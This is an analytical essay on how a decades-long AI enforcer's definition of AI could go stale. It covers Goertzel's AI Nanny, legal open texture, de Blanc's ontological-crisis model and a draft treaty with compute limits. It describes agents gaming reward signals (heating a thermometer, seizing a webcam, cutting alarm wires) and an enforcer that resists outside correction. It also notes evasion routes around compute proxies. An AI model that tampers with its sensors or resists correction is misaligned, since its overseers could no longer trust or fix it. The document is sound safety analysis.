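# How an AI enforcer's definition of artificial intelligence could go out of date

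## What a long-lived enforcer is and why it needs a definition

An AI enforcer is a system, wholly or partly an AI, that would detect and stop forbidden AI development over decades. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from the literature on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. If making superintelligence safe takes longer than building it, someone has to stop everyone from building it until it can be made safe. Some writers doubt that human institutions are quick or united enough to do this.

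An enforcer needs a definition of AI to tell what is forbidden from what is permitted. The people who write that definition have only the concepts of their own time. In the 2020s, they think of AI as computer programs that run on chips. An enforcer with a two-century term would still be applying their definition to machines, organisms and institutions that none of them had imagined.

### The AI Nanny and its variants

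The AI researcher Ben Goertzel first set out the proposal in detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He was concerned about the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which machines much smarter than people transform the world faster than anyone can follow. Goertzel reasoned that nobody can halt technology, that it gives small and unskilled groups more and more destructive power, and that people will become less and less able to keep watch. He also thought a caretaker would be easier to build than an AI that could bring about a good Singularity. Because he disliked the idea of a permanent freeze, he proposed a caretaker that would be temporary, like a nanny.

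The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of a human mind. Goertzel wanted it to be only mildly superhuman, by which he meant perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose the actions it calculated would serve them best.

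Some of those goals concern welfare, namely helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The ban is a single broad mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. The remaining items restrain the Nanny. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals. It would also have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. He suggested that people might launch it again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved by then. His journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*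 (2012), also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

The Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals conflicts with its duty to listen, because resisting change makes it hard to repair as well as hard to corrupt. Goertzel conceded that stating the goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the Nanny might also misread the instruction to be open-minded. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might spot a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo it.

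The listening clause also has a gap. It covers a Nanny that misreads its goals, but not obviously one that reads them exactly as written after the world has changed so much that they have become the wrong goals. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, summarises the clause as an ability to reinterpret goals at human prompting, which sounds broader than Goertzel's clause.

The same summary records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, an AI that keeps goals good for humanity however powerful it becomes. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be the harder project, as wholly implausible. He argued that a Friendly AI must keep its goals intact while it rebuilds its own mind, and a Nanny need not. That is a fair reply about self-modification,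 but the objection still holds for specifying goals, because both projects require somebody to write down what the machine should bring about or prevent, in terms that still pick out the right things much later.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin accepted that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back every problem of control, so he described one without superintelligence. His "AI Police" is a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, which has no general ability and relies on access to masses of data. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would use this software to gain a decisive advantage over all rivals, then install monitoring in every research centre capable of forbidden work and watch for signs of danger. Turchin does not recommend the plan, which he says could be immoral and could start a world war. He also sees a dilemma for the resulting world government. If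 it refuses advanced AI, it may fail to foresee new risks, and if it adopts advanced AI, it faces the control problem again. An enforcer kept simple for safety would therefore be poorly equipped to notice that its own definition had gone out of date. Turchin was writing around 2018, when he could describe narrow AI as advancing and general AI as lagging. Since then, much of the progress has come from general-purpose models.

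A related idea is the pivotal act, which contributors to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, use to mean an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. *Pivotal Act Intentions* criticises a version in which one team uses a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects, by force though perhaps without violence. *Pivotal act*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives the example of a swarm of tiny machines that melts all GPUs (the graphics processors on which most present AI runs). That example defines what is banned by the hardware of its day.

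### Purpose, category and proxy

A ban has three layers. The purpose is the harm the ban is meant to prevent. The category is the class of things it forbids in order to prevent that harm. The proxy is the measurable sign an official uses to recognise a member of that class.

The purpose of a minimum drinking age of 21, for example, is to prevent the damage people do when they drink before they can handle it. The category is drinking by anyone under 21. The proxy is the date of birth on the ID card the bartender checks. The bartender doesn't observe the customer's maturity or, strictly speaking, their age.

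Such a rule goes wrong in two ways. A missed case is something dangerous that the definition fails to cover. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's theory of rules, mentions people over 21 who cannot use alcohol responsibly. A wrongful ban is something harmless or valuable that the definition forbids, such as a glass of wine for a sensible twenty-year-old. Relying on the card adds more errors, since a teenager with a good forgery gets served and a forty-year-old who forgot his wallet is refused.

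On Schauer's view, as DeCew presents it, errors of this kind don't make a rule defective, but they do raise the question of whether to keep or revise it. In the meantime the rule is "entrenched", meaning that it still applies even where experience conflicts with the reason behind it. A bartender who could waive the drinking age for anyone who seemed mature would be applying a personal opinion instead of a limit. People accept some mistakes in return for knowing what the rule requires, which is sensible when they can roughly estimate how many mistakes there will be. Nobody can estimate that for a ban on dangerous AI that lasts for generations, because the number depends on what people will invent.

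Even a very clever enforcer has reasons to keep the category and the proxy rather than simply serve the purpose. Goertzel leans towards doing without them. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, he told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But people who live under a ban need to know in advance what they may build, and anyone who wants to check the enforcer's conduct needs a standard to check it against. Purposes also raise a difficulty of their own, which philosophers of language and law worked out long before anyone proposed a Nanny.

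### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) restates his idea: a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any fact outside language settles whether P applies to *a*. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. Nothing that English speakers have said or done settles whether such an animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

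Open texture is different from vagueness. Waismann wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." "Tall" is vague, and we can sharpen it by agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. Waismann's other example was gold, which chemists of his day could define very exactly by its spectrum. If somebody found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation, the definition wouldn't settle whether it was gold, and nobody could have seen that gap beforehand.

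Shapiro and Roberts also borrow an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy that is closer to an enforcer's situation. The word "mother" was not vague before reproductive technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. After that, the question of which woman was the real mother no longer had an answer. Nobody had needed to state the assumption behind the word, that one woman does all three. A definition of AI could easily rest on a similar assumption, for instance that a mind is either born or programmed.

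When an odd case turns up, speakers can easily resolve it by deciding whether the word applies, letting the word take on two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". All of these require the freedom to change how words are used, which an enforcer with a strong inhibition against altering its goals would not have.

Some philosophers hold that a few words lack open texture because they name natural kinds, classes with boundaries in nature that scientists gradually discover. If "superintelligence" were such a word, an enforcer could leave its boundaries to future research. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that it is hard to establish whether a given term is meant to name a natural kind, and that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. A ban classifies things in order to prevent harm, so the categories of even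 a finished science of intelligence might not suit it.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he grants that the rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traces the difficulty to two handicaps of anyone who makes rules for the future. The first is ignorance of fact, because the legislators did not foresee the toy car. The second is indeterminacy of aim. The legislators had decided that quiet was worth the exclusion of cars, but they had never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, so they had no aim on that point for an interpreter to find. Someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

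Hart said such choices are needed because "we are men, not gods". A superhuman enforcer would probably be less ignorant of the facts than we are, but it would still face indeterminacy of aim, because no amount of intelligence can discover a decision that people have not made. The enforcer could try to forecast the decision, and Goertzel's clause about what a strong majority would oppose amounts to such a forecast. But the clause can only stop the Nanny from acting, so it doesn't help with a missed case, where the Nanny fails by not acting.

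Hart also warned against the opposite policy of freezing a rule's meaning by picking a few features of the plain cases and treating them as decisive forever. This provides certainty, but only by settling future questions "in the dark".

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that even the plain cases depend on purpose. He asked whether a rule against vehicles in the park would forbid patriots from mounting a military truck in perfect working order on a pedestal there as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, answers that the example has force only because a truck is plainly a vehicle; a bed of poppies would have puzzled nobody. He argues that words have meaning apart from the purpose of the rule they appear in, which is why the two can conflict. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a tired traveller nods off while waiting for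 a late train and so breaks a rule against sleeping in the station, though the rule was meant only to stop homeless people from living there. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) denies that open texture makes every legal rule open to override.

The designers of an enforcer have to choose between these two views in practice. An enforcer that followed Fuller could set its wording aside whenever it judged that the purpose required it, and everyone else would have to trust that judgement. One that kept to its wording would be easier to predict, but it would sometimes arrest people the rule was not meant to catch, such as the sleeping traveller.

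### Three ways a definition goes stale

The proxy can stop tracking the category. If perfect forgeries of identity cards become cheap, the bartender can no longer rely on checking them, even though the drinking age is as sensible as ever. An enforcer that looks for GPUs has the same problem once people can run dangerous AI on something else. In such cases the law can stay the same, but somebody has to find a better proxy.

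The category can also stop matching the law's purpose. Suppose a chemist invents a drink that intoxicates without containing alcohol. Teenagers could then get drunk even if every ID card were genuine and nobody under 21 drank alcohol. If the chemist instead made a drink that contained alcohol but had none of its effects, the law would forbid a harmless drink. Checking ID cards more accurately would solve neither problem. Somebody with authority would have to redefine the category, and they would need to know what the ban was for.

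Finally, the enforcer's own model of the world can change. Suppose doctors learn to suspend a human body for ten years at a time, and a customer born 25 years ago walks in with the body of a fifteen-year-old. "Age" could now mean either of two quantities, and the law doesn't specify which one counts. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. When an agent has replaced the ontology in which its goal is stated, theorists call this an ontological crisis. Learning alone can cause one inside the enforcer, without any new product on the market to alert people outside. Not every such change does damage. Chemists used to define gold by its spectrum and now define it by its atomic number, but as Shapiro and Roberts remark, it seems intuitively to have been the same concept all along.

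### What long tenure and great power add

Human regulators are prone to all this too. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), from the Technology Liberation Front, calls the tendency of innovation to outrun laws and regulations the "pacing problem". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, lawmakers have repeatedly been frightened by new technologies and responded with "bespoke but brittle rules". It favours relying on the general-purpose principles of the common law instead.

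Even an ordinary word can divide human judges. *Law and Language* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes *Garner v Burr* (1951), in which Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The law required any "vehicle" on the road to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision because one purpose of the law was to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry. The magistrates' mistake, if it was one, concerned only one man. A higher court could correct it, and Parliament could have rewritten the Act.

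An enforcer with a term of 200 years would have much more time to go wrong. Anyone who wants to build the forbidden thing could spend that time looking for a route that the proxy does not detect, so missed cases would be found deliberately rather than by chance. The drafters would die early in the term, and their purpose would survive only as a text, with nobody left to say what they had meant by it. An enforcer that keeps learning for two centuries may well revise its picture of the world many times, and could mistranslate its goal each time.

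An enforcer's power makes each of its errors more harmful. If the whole world relies on one enforcer, nobody else is looking for what it misses, and Turchin worries that overcentralised systems tend to have a blind spot at their own centre. Wrongful bans also become harder to detect. When one country bans something harmless, its neighbours may permit it, and after a few years everyone can see that no disaster followed. An effective worldwide ban prevents that evidence from ever existing. Goertzel's mandate against technologies that threaten the Nanny's ability to pursue its goals adds another hazard, because it could cover tools for correcting the Nanny from outside.

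Goertzel complains that government agencies are slow and unsophisticated, and a machine of the kind he describes could in principle rewrite an outdated definition much faster than a legislature could. Whether it would do so depends on where its designers put the definition. If they wrote it into the Nanny's goals, its strong inhibition against changing those goals would also preserve the outdated definition.

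## A formal model of a goal whose concepts are replaced

An inhibition against changing goals protects the wording of a goal, but not the concepts that the wording relies on. An agent could keep its goal word for word for two centuries and still stop believing in the things the goal mentions as it learned about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) stated this problem mathematically and proposed a solution for very small worlds.

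Each of De Blanc's agents has a goal written as a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every possible state in the agent's ontology, with higher numbers for better states. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designer can write the goal as a rule about moving atoms. Then the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined objects nor basic ingredients of the world. Its new ontology may not include atoms. Until the agent somehow translates the old rule, it cannot tell a good state from a bad one, so it cannot plan.

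One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of a sensor reading, such as the temperature on a thermometer. The reading stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about its cause. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, since it tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. An agent with a thermometer goal could hold a match under the thermometer. The article *ontology identification* makes the same point about an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. If its goal is to see pictures of diamonds, it will take control of its own webcam. Similarly, an enforcer whose goal is to keep its alarms silent would keep that goal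 through any change of ontology, but it could cut the alarm wires and no longer prevent anything.

### Matching an old model to a new one

De Blanc uses a simple kind of ontology called a finite state model. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a next state that depends on the previous state and the action, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that next state. Both the move and the reading can be random. A set of transition matrices and an output matrix describe the model completely. For each action x, the transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of each possible next state from each current state. The output matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

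The agent starts with a model, O₀, and a utility function, U, that scores the model's states. It then comes to believe that a new model, O₁, is more accurate, but U doesn't score O₁'s states. De Blanc's solution is a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. The agent gives each new state the score of the old state it corresponds to. The translated goal is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". If the correspondence is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state that scores 1, and with probability 0.3 to one that scores 0, the new state scores 0.7.

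The method then depends on choosing φ well. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. De Blanc expects the structures to be similar because both models describe the same reality. That is reasonable for two plans of one building, but less obviously so for classical and quantum physics, the paper's opening example. The rule about labels also matters for a ban, because labelling a state "forbidden" does not help the agent find that state again in a new ontology. Only the state's behaviour and the sensor readings it produces can carry over.

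A state-for-state match works in both directions, so de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, called φ⁻¹ even though it need not be an exact inverse. Together, the two maps should let the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back, the answer should match the new model's prediction. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old model, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings. Computer scientists call this relationship bisimulation.

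Two different models will rarely match perfectly, so de Blanc measures the mismatch using Kullback-Leibler divergence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains it in terms of surprise. The less probable you thought an outcome was, the more it surprises you. The divergence is the average extra surprise from relying on the wrong probabilities instead of the right ones. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree exactly, and infinite if something you thought impossible happens.

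Writing D(P‖Q) for the total divergence between two tables, with P as the correct one and Q as the approximation, de Blanc's program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms measure how badly the old model imitates the new one, first in the effects of actions and then in sensor readings. The last two measure how badly the new model imitates the old one. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

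### Four squares become five

The paper's worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and if it walks into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the second and third squares look the same. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, while every other square scores 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares, perhaps by counting its steps from one end to the other.

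De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should now stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor. A less plausible answer is that it should stand one square short of the end, which is still the fourth square from the left, and any other answer would seem odd.

The program searched for the two maps by hill climbing, a method that starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until no small change helps. Such a search can get stuck on an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and the program did find several different stopping points. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

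| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new square translates into old ones. The fifth new square corresponds to the fourth old square, so the translated goal assigns 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square. The agent still goes to the end, as de Blanc thought it should.

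De Blanc also remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly restores the original information. This is roughly true for the old squares. The second and third return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, and the end squares almost always do. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either its left-hand neighbour (0.360) or its right-hand one (0.355). The old model has no square corresponding to this newly discovered one, so the round trip mostly loses it.

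φ matches the new ends closely to the old ones because the agent's sensors distinguish the ends from the other squares. If φ matched the new right-hand end to the old one with probability p, the old model would predict the reading "right end" with probability p, when the correct probability is 1. This would add −log p to the mismatch, which in natural logarithms is 0 if p is 1, about 0.69 if p is a half, and infinite if p is 0. The walls also distinguish the ends, since they are the only squares where a step can leave the agent in place.

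The sensor readings do not determine which old square the new middle square matches. Its correct reading is "neither end", which both the second and the third old squares produce, so the program can divide the middle square between them in any proportion without making the sensor readings less accurate. The proportion then depends only on the effects of the agent's steps, which favor the two old squares equally because the middle square is equally far from both ends.

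### A ban on a middle square

De Blanc chose a goal at one end of the corridor. The paper does not try other goals, but anyone can work out how they would translate by applying the published φ to different scores:

| Old squares that score 1 | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (de Blanc's goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
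| Second and third | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

Here a score of 1 means "forbidden". If the ban covered only the second old square, or only the third, the new middle square is about half forbidden. If it covered both, the new square lies between two forbidden ones and is forbidden too (its score is 0.999 instead of 1 because of rounding error). So the method works for a new thing in the middle of a category, but not for one on the boundary.

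An agent whose goal was to stand on the second square could ignore all this, because it could go to the new second square, which still scores a full 1. An enforcer can't, because other people choose which squares to stand on and it has to decide what to do about each of them.

A score of one half is also different from ordinary uncertainty. If an enforcer thinks there is a 50% chance that a warehouse contains forbidden chips, it can send someone to look. In the corridor, further observation wouldn't help, because the enforcer could know exactly which square a person is standing on and how the corridor works, and still get a score of about one half.

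It could adopt a rule of thumb, such as treating anything above 0.5 as forbidden. Then a ban on the second old square would extend to the new one (0.503), and a ban on the third would not (0.496). But this difference depends on which pair of maps the program happens to find. The corridor looks the same from either end, so the mirror image of any pair fits equally well and swaps the two numbers. Another run could just as easily have extended the ban on the third square instead of the ban on the second.

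One reader complained in a forum discussion that the paper doesn't explain why it uses Kullback-Leibler divergence rather than some other measure. The choice makes no difference for the middle square. Any measure that depends only on structure must treat left and right alike, so it will either split the new square evenly between the second and third squares or find two opposite answers that fit equally well. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because whoever forbade the second square and permitted the third never considered a square between them, so the goal lacks the information needed to classify it. This is an example of Hart's indeterminacy of aim.

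Averaging works better for goals that come in degrees. Suppose the agent scores 0, 1, 2 or 3 according to how far right it stands. The translated scores for the five new squares are 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which is sensible, if slightly uneven. Another forum critic had worried that U∘φ would turn a smooth goal into a staircase. If ten positions turned out to be a hundred, all the new positions that used to count as one would score the same. That would happen if φ assigned every new position to exactly one old one, but as someone replied, φ gives probabilities, which can change gradually along the line. An in-between score makes sense for a goal about temperature, but a person who wants to build something needs to know whether it is allowed.

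### What the method cannot yet do

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that it will lead to further work rather than settle the subject. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change, but an enforcer with a term of 200 years would surely replace its instruments many times. In the corridor example, the sensors also keep the ends in place, so changing the sensors would remove the best anchor just when the agent might need it. De Blanc leaves this problem to others, along with models that are continuous or that divide time into steps of different lengths.

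De Blanc says the method is also not computationally tractable for large ontologies. The map between a four-state model and a five-state one has 20 entries, but the map between two models with a million states each would have a trillion. The world's laboratories could be arranged in far more than a million ways.

Both models must also be available as explicit tables. De Blanc notes that programmers who assign utilities by hand must understand the ontology, and they may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience. This is the central difficulty in *ontology identification*. AIXI's hypotheses about the world can be any computer program that predicts its sensor readings. Even if one of those programs contained an atom-by-atom model of the world, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Researchers are still working on how to translate between learned concepts.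 For example, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's.

De Blanc suggests that in practice the programmer would specify a family of ontologies and use the method to translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then never meet an ontology for which it had no goal. This could work for corridors of unknown length. For an enforcer, the drafters would have to list the concepts that people and machines might be using in 200 years, which they cannot do.

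### An agent that never changes its concepts

Another forum critic doubted that a crisis of this kind would happen. De Blanc's agent explicitly moves from one ontology to another, but the critic argued that an agent can never abandon its ontology if designers write its prior (its starting beliefs about which worlds are possible) in the same ontology as its goal. New evidence will either make the agent more and more confused or lead it to model the new facts using the old concepts. Its goal still applies unchanged, although the goal may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended.

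The article *ontology identification* describes an agent that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they allow the agent to consider only universes built from classical atoms. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest available explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. So it tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer, and it's hard to guess what it would do in ours.

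The agent never finds that its goal lacks a meaning, so by its own standards nothing has gone wrong and it has no reason to ask for help. An enforcer built this way, with an ontology of programs, chips and human beings, might respond to a dangerous new kind of mind by searching ever harder for the hidden chips it assumes are running that mind.

The critic is right about agents with a fixed set of concepts, but de Blanc's problem remains. Such an agent will pursue its goal according to a mistaken model of the world, while one that can form new concepts needs some way to translate its goal. The article calls this translation "utility rebinding". For example, an agent that makes diamonds should notice that what it used to call a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. The article says that nobody has even a candidate formula for this.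 That is a little unfair to de Blanc, whose φ is one, although only for toy worlds.

The same critic also thought that designers were unlikely to write a prior and a goal by hand in one shared ontology. On this view, how well an agent extends its values to new cases in general matters more. An agent that did this well before a crisis would very probably go on doing it well afterwards. This is encouraging, but the agent would still have to extend its values well in everyday cases, which can be just as hard.

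### New concepts and new things

In an ontological crisis, the agent changes its account of a world that has stayed the same. The corridor, for example, always had five squares. But a definition can also fail when the agent's ontology is adequate, because someone has made a thing that falls between its categories. Hart's electric toy car was such a thing, and nobody had to revise their picture of the world to understand it.

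A crisis can produce cases of this second sort, because it often reveals that things have parts. Once the diamond-maker knows about neutrons, it can see that carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. It then has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. *Ontology identification* compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but have smaller frontal cortexes and no capacity for recursive language. More facts about chimpanzee brains would not settle that question, because it is partly about values. The article suggests separating the problem of redefining a concept from the problem of deciding such cases, for instance by first asking how an agent would redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind.

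New machines appear every year, but an enforcer would probably have to replace the concepts in its ban much less often. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that everything people value exists only in high-level models of the world, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so we can keep our values when our knowledge of physics changes radically. Laws against theft, for example, did not have to change when physicists discovered quantum mechanics. A ban that refers to programs, chips and training runs uses concepts at the same level, so a revolution in physics probably wouldn't force the enforcer to replace them.

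High-level concepts can change too. *Embedded Agency* raises that possibility only in a footnote and leaves it open. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) describes an AI trained to value transparency, which its designers take to mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The AI then becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it actually reached its answers. "Transparency" now has two meanings, and the training never distinguished between them. Spizzirri contrasts this with an ordinary shift in statistics, which engineers can correct by retraining on new data. Here the new data would still use the same word for both meanings. That seems too pessimistic, because retraining could still work, but only if someone notices the split and labels the two meanings separately.

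An enforcer's internal concepts might also change more often than its picture of physics. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and that this could be enough to disconnect its goal from diamonds. An enforcer would run this risk every time engineers retrained or upgraded it. People outside can see a new machine, but they can detect a change in how the enforcer represents "computer" only by checking whether it still applies the ban as it did before.

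## A draft treaty against superintelligence and its definition of AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of a draft treaty, with notes explaining the drafters' choices. The ban is written for human inspectors to apply, and nobody has yet written one for an AI enforcer. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

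Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Most of the numerical limits concern training, the process in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an AI until it performs well. The coalition's technical staff would inspect chips, approve training runs and update the definitions when necessary. Anyone who set up an AI enforcer now would need a text that serves much the same purpose.

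### The clauses and their layers

The draft agreement measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of arithmetic steps. It measures the speed of computers in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI. Its main clauses cover all three layers of a ban:

| Clause | What it provides | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble and Article I | States will not build superintelligence "by any means", because it could kill everyone | Purpose |
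| Artificial intelligence | A "computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action | Category |
| Superintelligence | Any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Category, worded in terms of the purpose |
| Presumption | Unauthorised work above the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence | Link from proxy to category |
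| Training run | A computational process that optimises an AI's parameters | Proxy |
| Training limits | Approval required above 10²² FLOP, prohibition above 10²⁴ FLOP | Proxy |
| Chip limit | Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents allowed only in monitored facilities | Proxy |

Scher and colleagues adapted their definition of AI from a whistleblower bill by the US senator Chuck Grassley. They admit that it is "possibly too broad", because it does not clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They avoided a narrow definition because researchers could race towards superintelligence by some other method if the treaty banned only machine learning. Even with the broad wording, they think a new paradigm (a basic approach to building AI), especially one that needed fewer AI chips, would probably force states to update the agreement and might make it much harder to enforce.

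The definition's breadth does limited harm because the draft lets people go on using AI. A spellchecker may count as AI, but it can be trained with less than 10²² FLOP. The draft is more likely to wrongly ban a large, harmless project, such as a weather model that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The technical staff could exempt such a model, as the drafters suggest for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Without an exemption, its developers would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

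The definition could also be too narrow. The draft defines superintelligence as a kind of AI, and AI as a kind of computational system. Something that could destroy humanity without being a computational system would therefore not count as superintelligence, however intelligent it was. The draft doesn't define "computational", and people disagree about whether, for example, a brain is computational.

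Inspectors cannot safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity, so the presumption lets them check whether a group has exceeded a limit on computation instead. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain weight of drugs is a dealer. A group that built superintelligence while staying within the computation limits would still break Article I, but inspectors would not discover the violation by checking those limits.

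The draft treaty counts a process as a training run only if it optimises an AI's parameters, which the drafters explain as the settings that control how information moves through a neural network. The process can use gradient-based optimisation (the usual method, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces errors) or any other kind of search or learning. Programmers who wrote an AI's rules by hand would optimise no parameters, so their work would count as zero FLOP and could never exceed a limit. The drafters rely on separate research restrictions for such cases, and they mention connectomics and brain-inspired AI as fields that these restrictions might have to cover.

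Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it, show inspectors the code and data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, a limit that developers already commonly exceed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect.

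The chip limit exists because inspectors can look for chips but cannot count the operations performed in a building they don't know about. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Together they perform about 1.58×10¹⁶ operations a second, which means they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that required approval, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. The drafters regard the chip limit as a guess. A note to a parallel treaty text, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe.

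### The EU's definition and a ban by outcome

Two other definitions can be tested alongside the draft agreement's, because they depend on different ideas. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after people start using it. The system must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would be far too broad as a description of something dangerous, since it covers software that recommends films. (The Act sorts AI systems by level of risk and bans only certain uses.) It might also be too narrow, because the system must be a machine. The draft agreement instead requires the system to compute, whatever it is made of.

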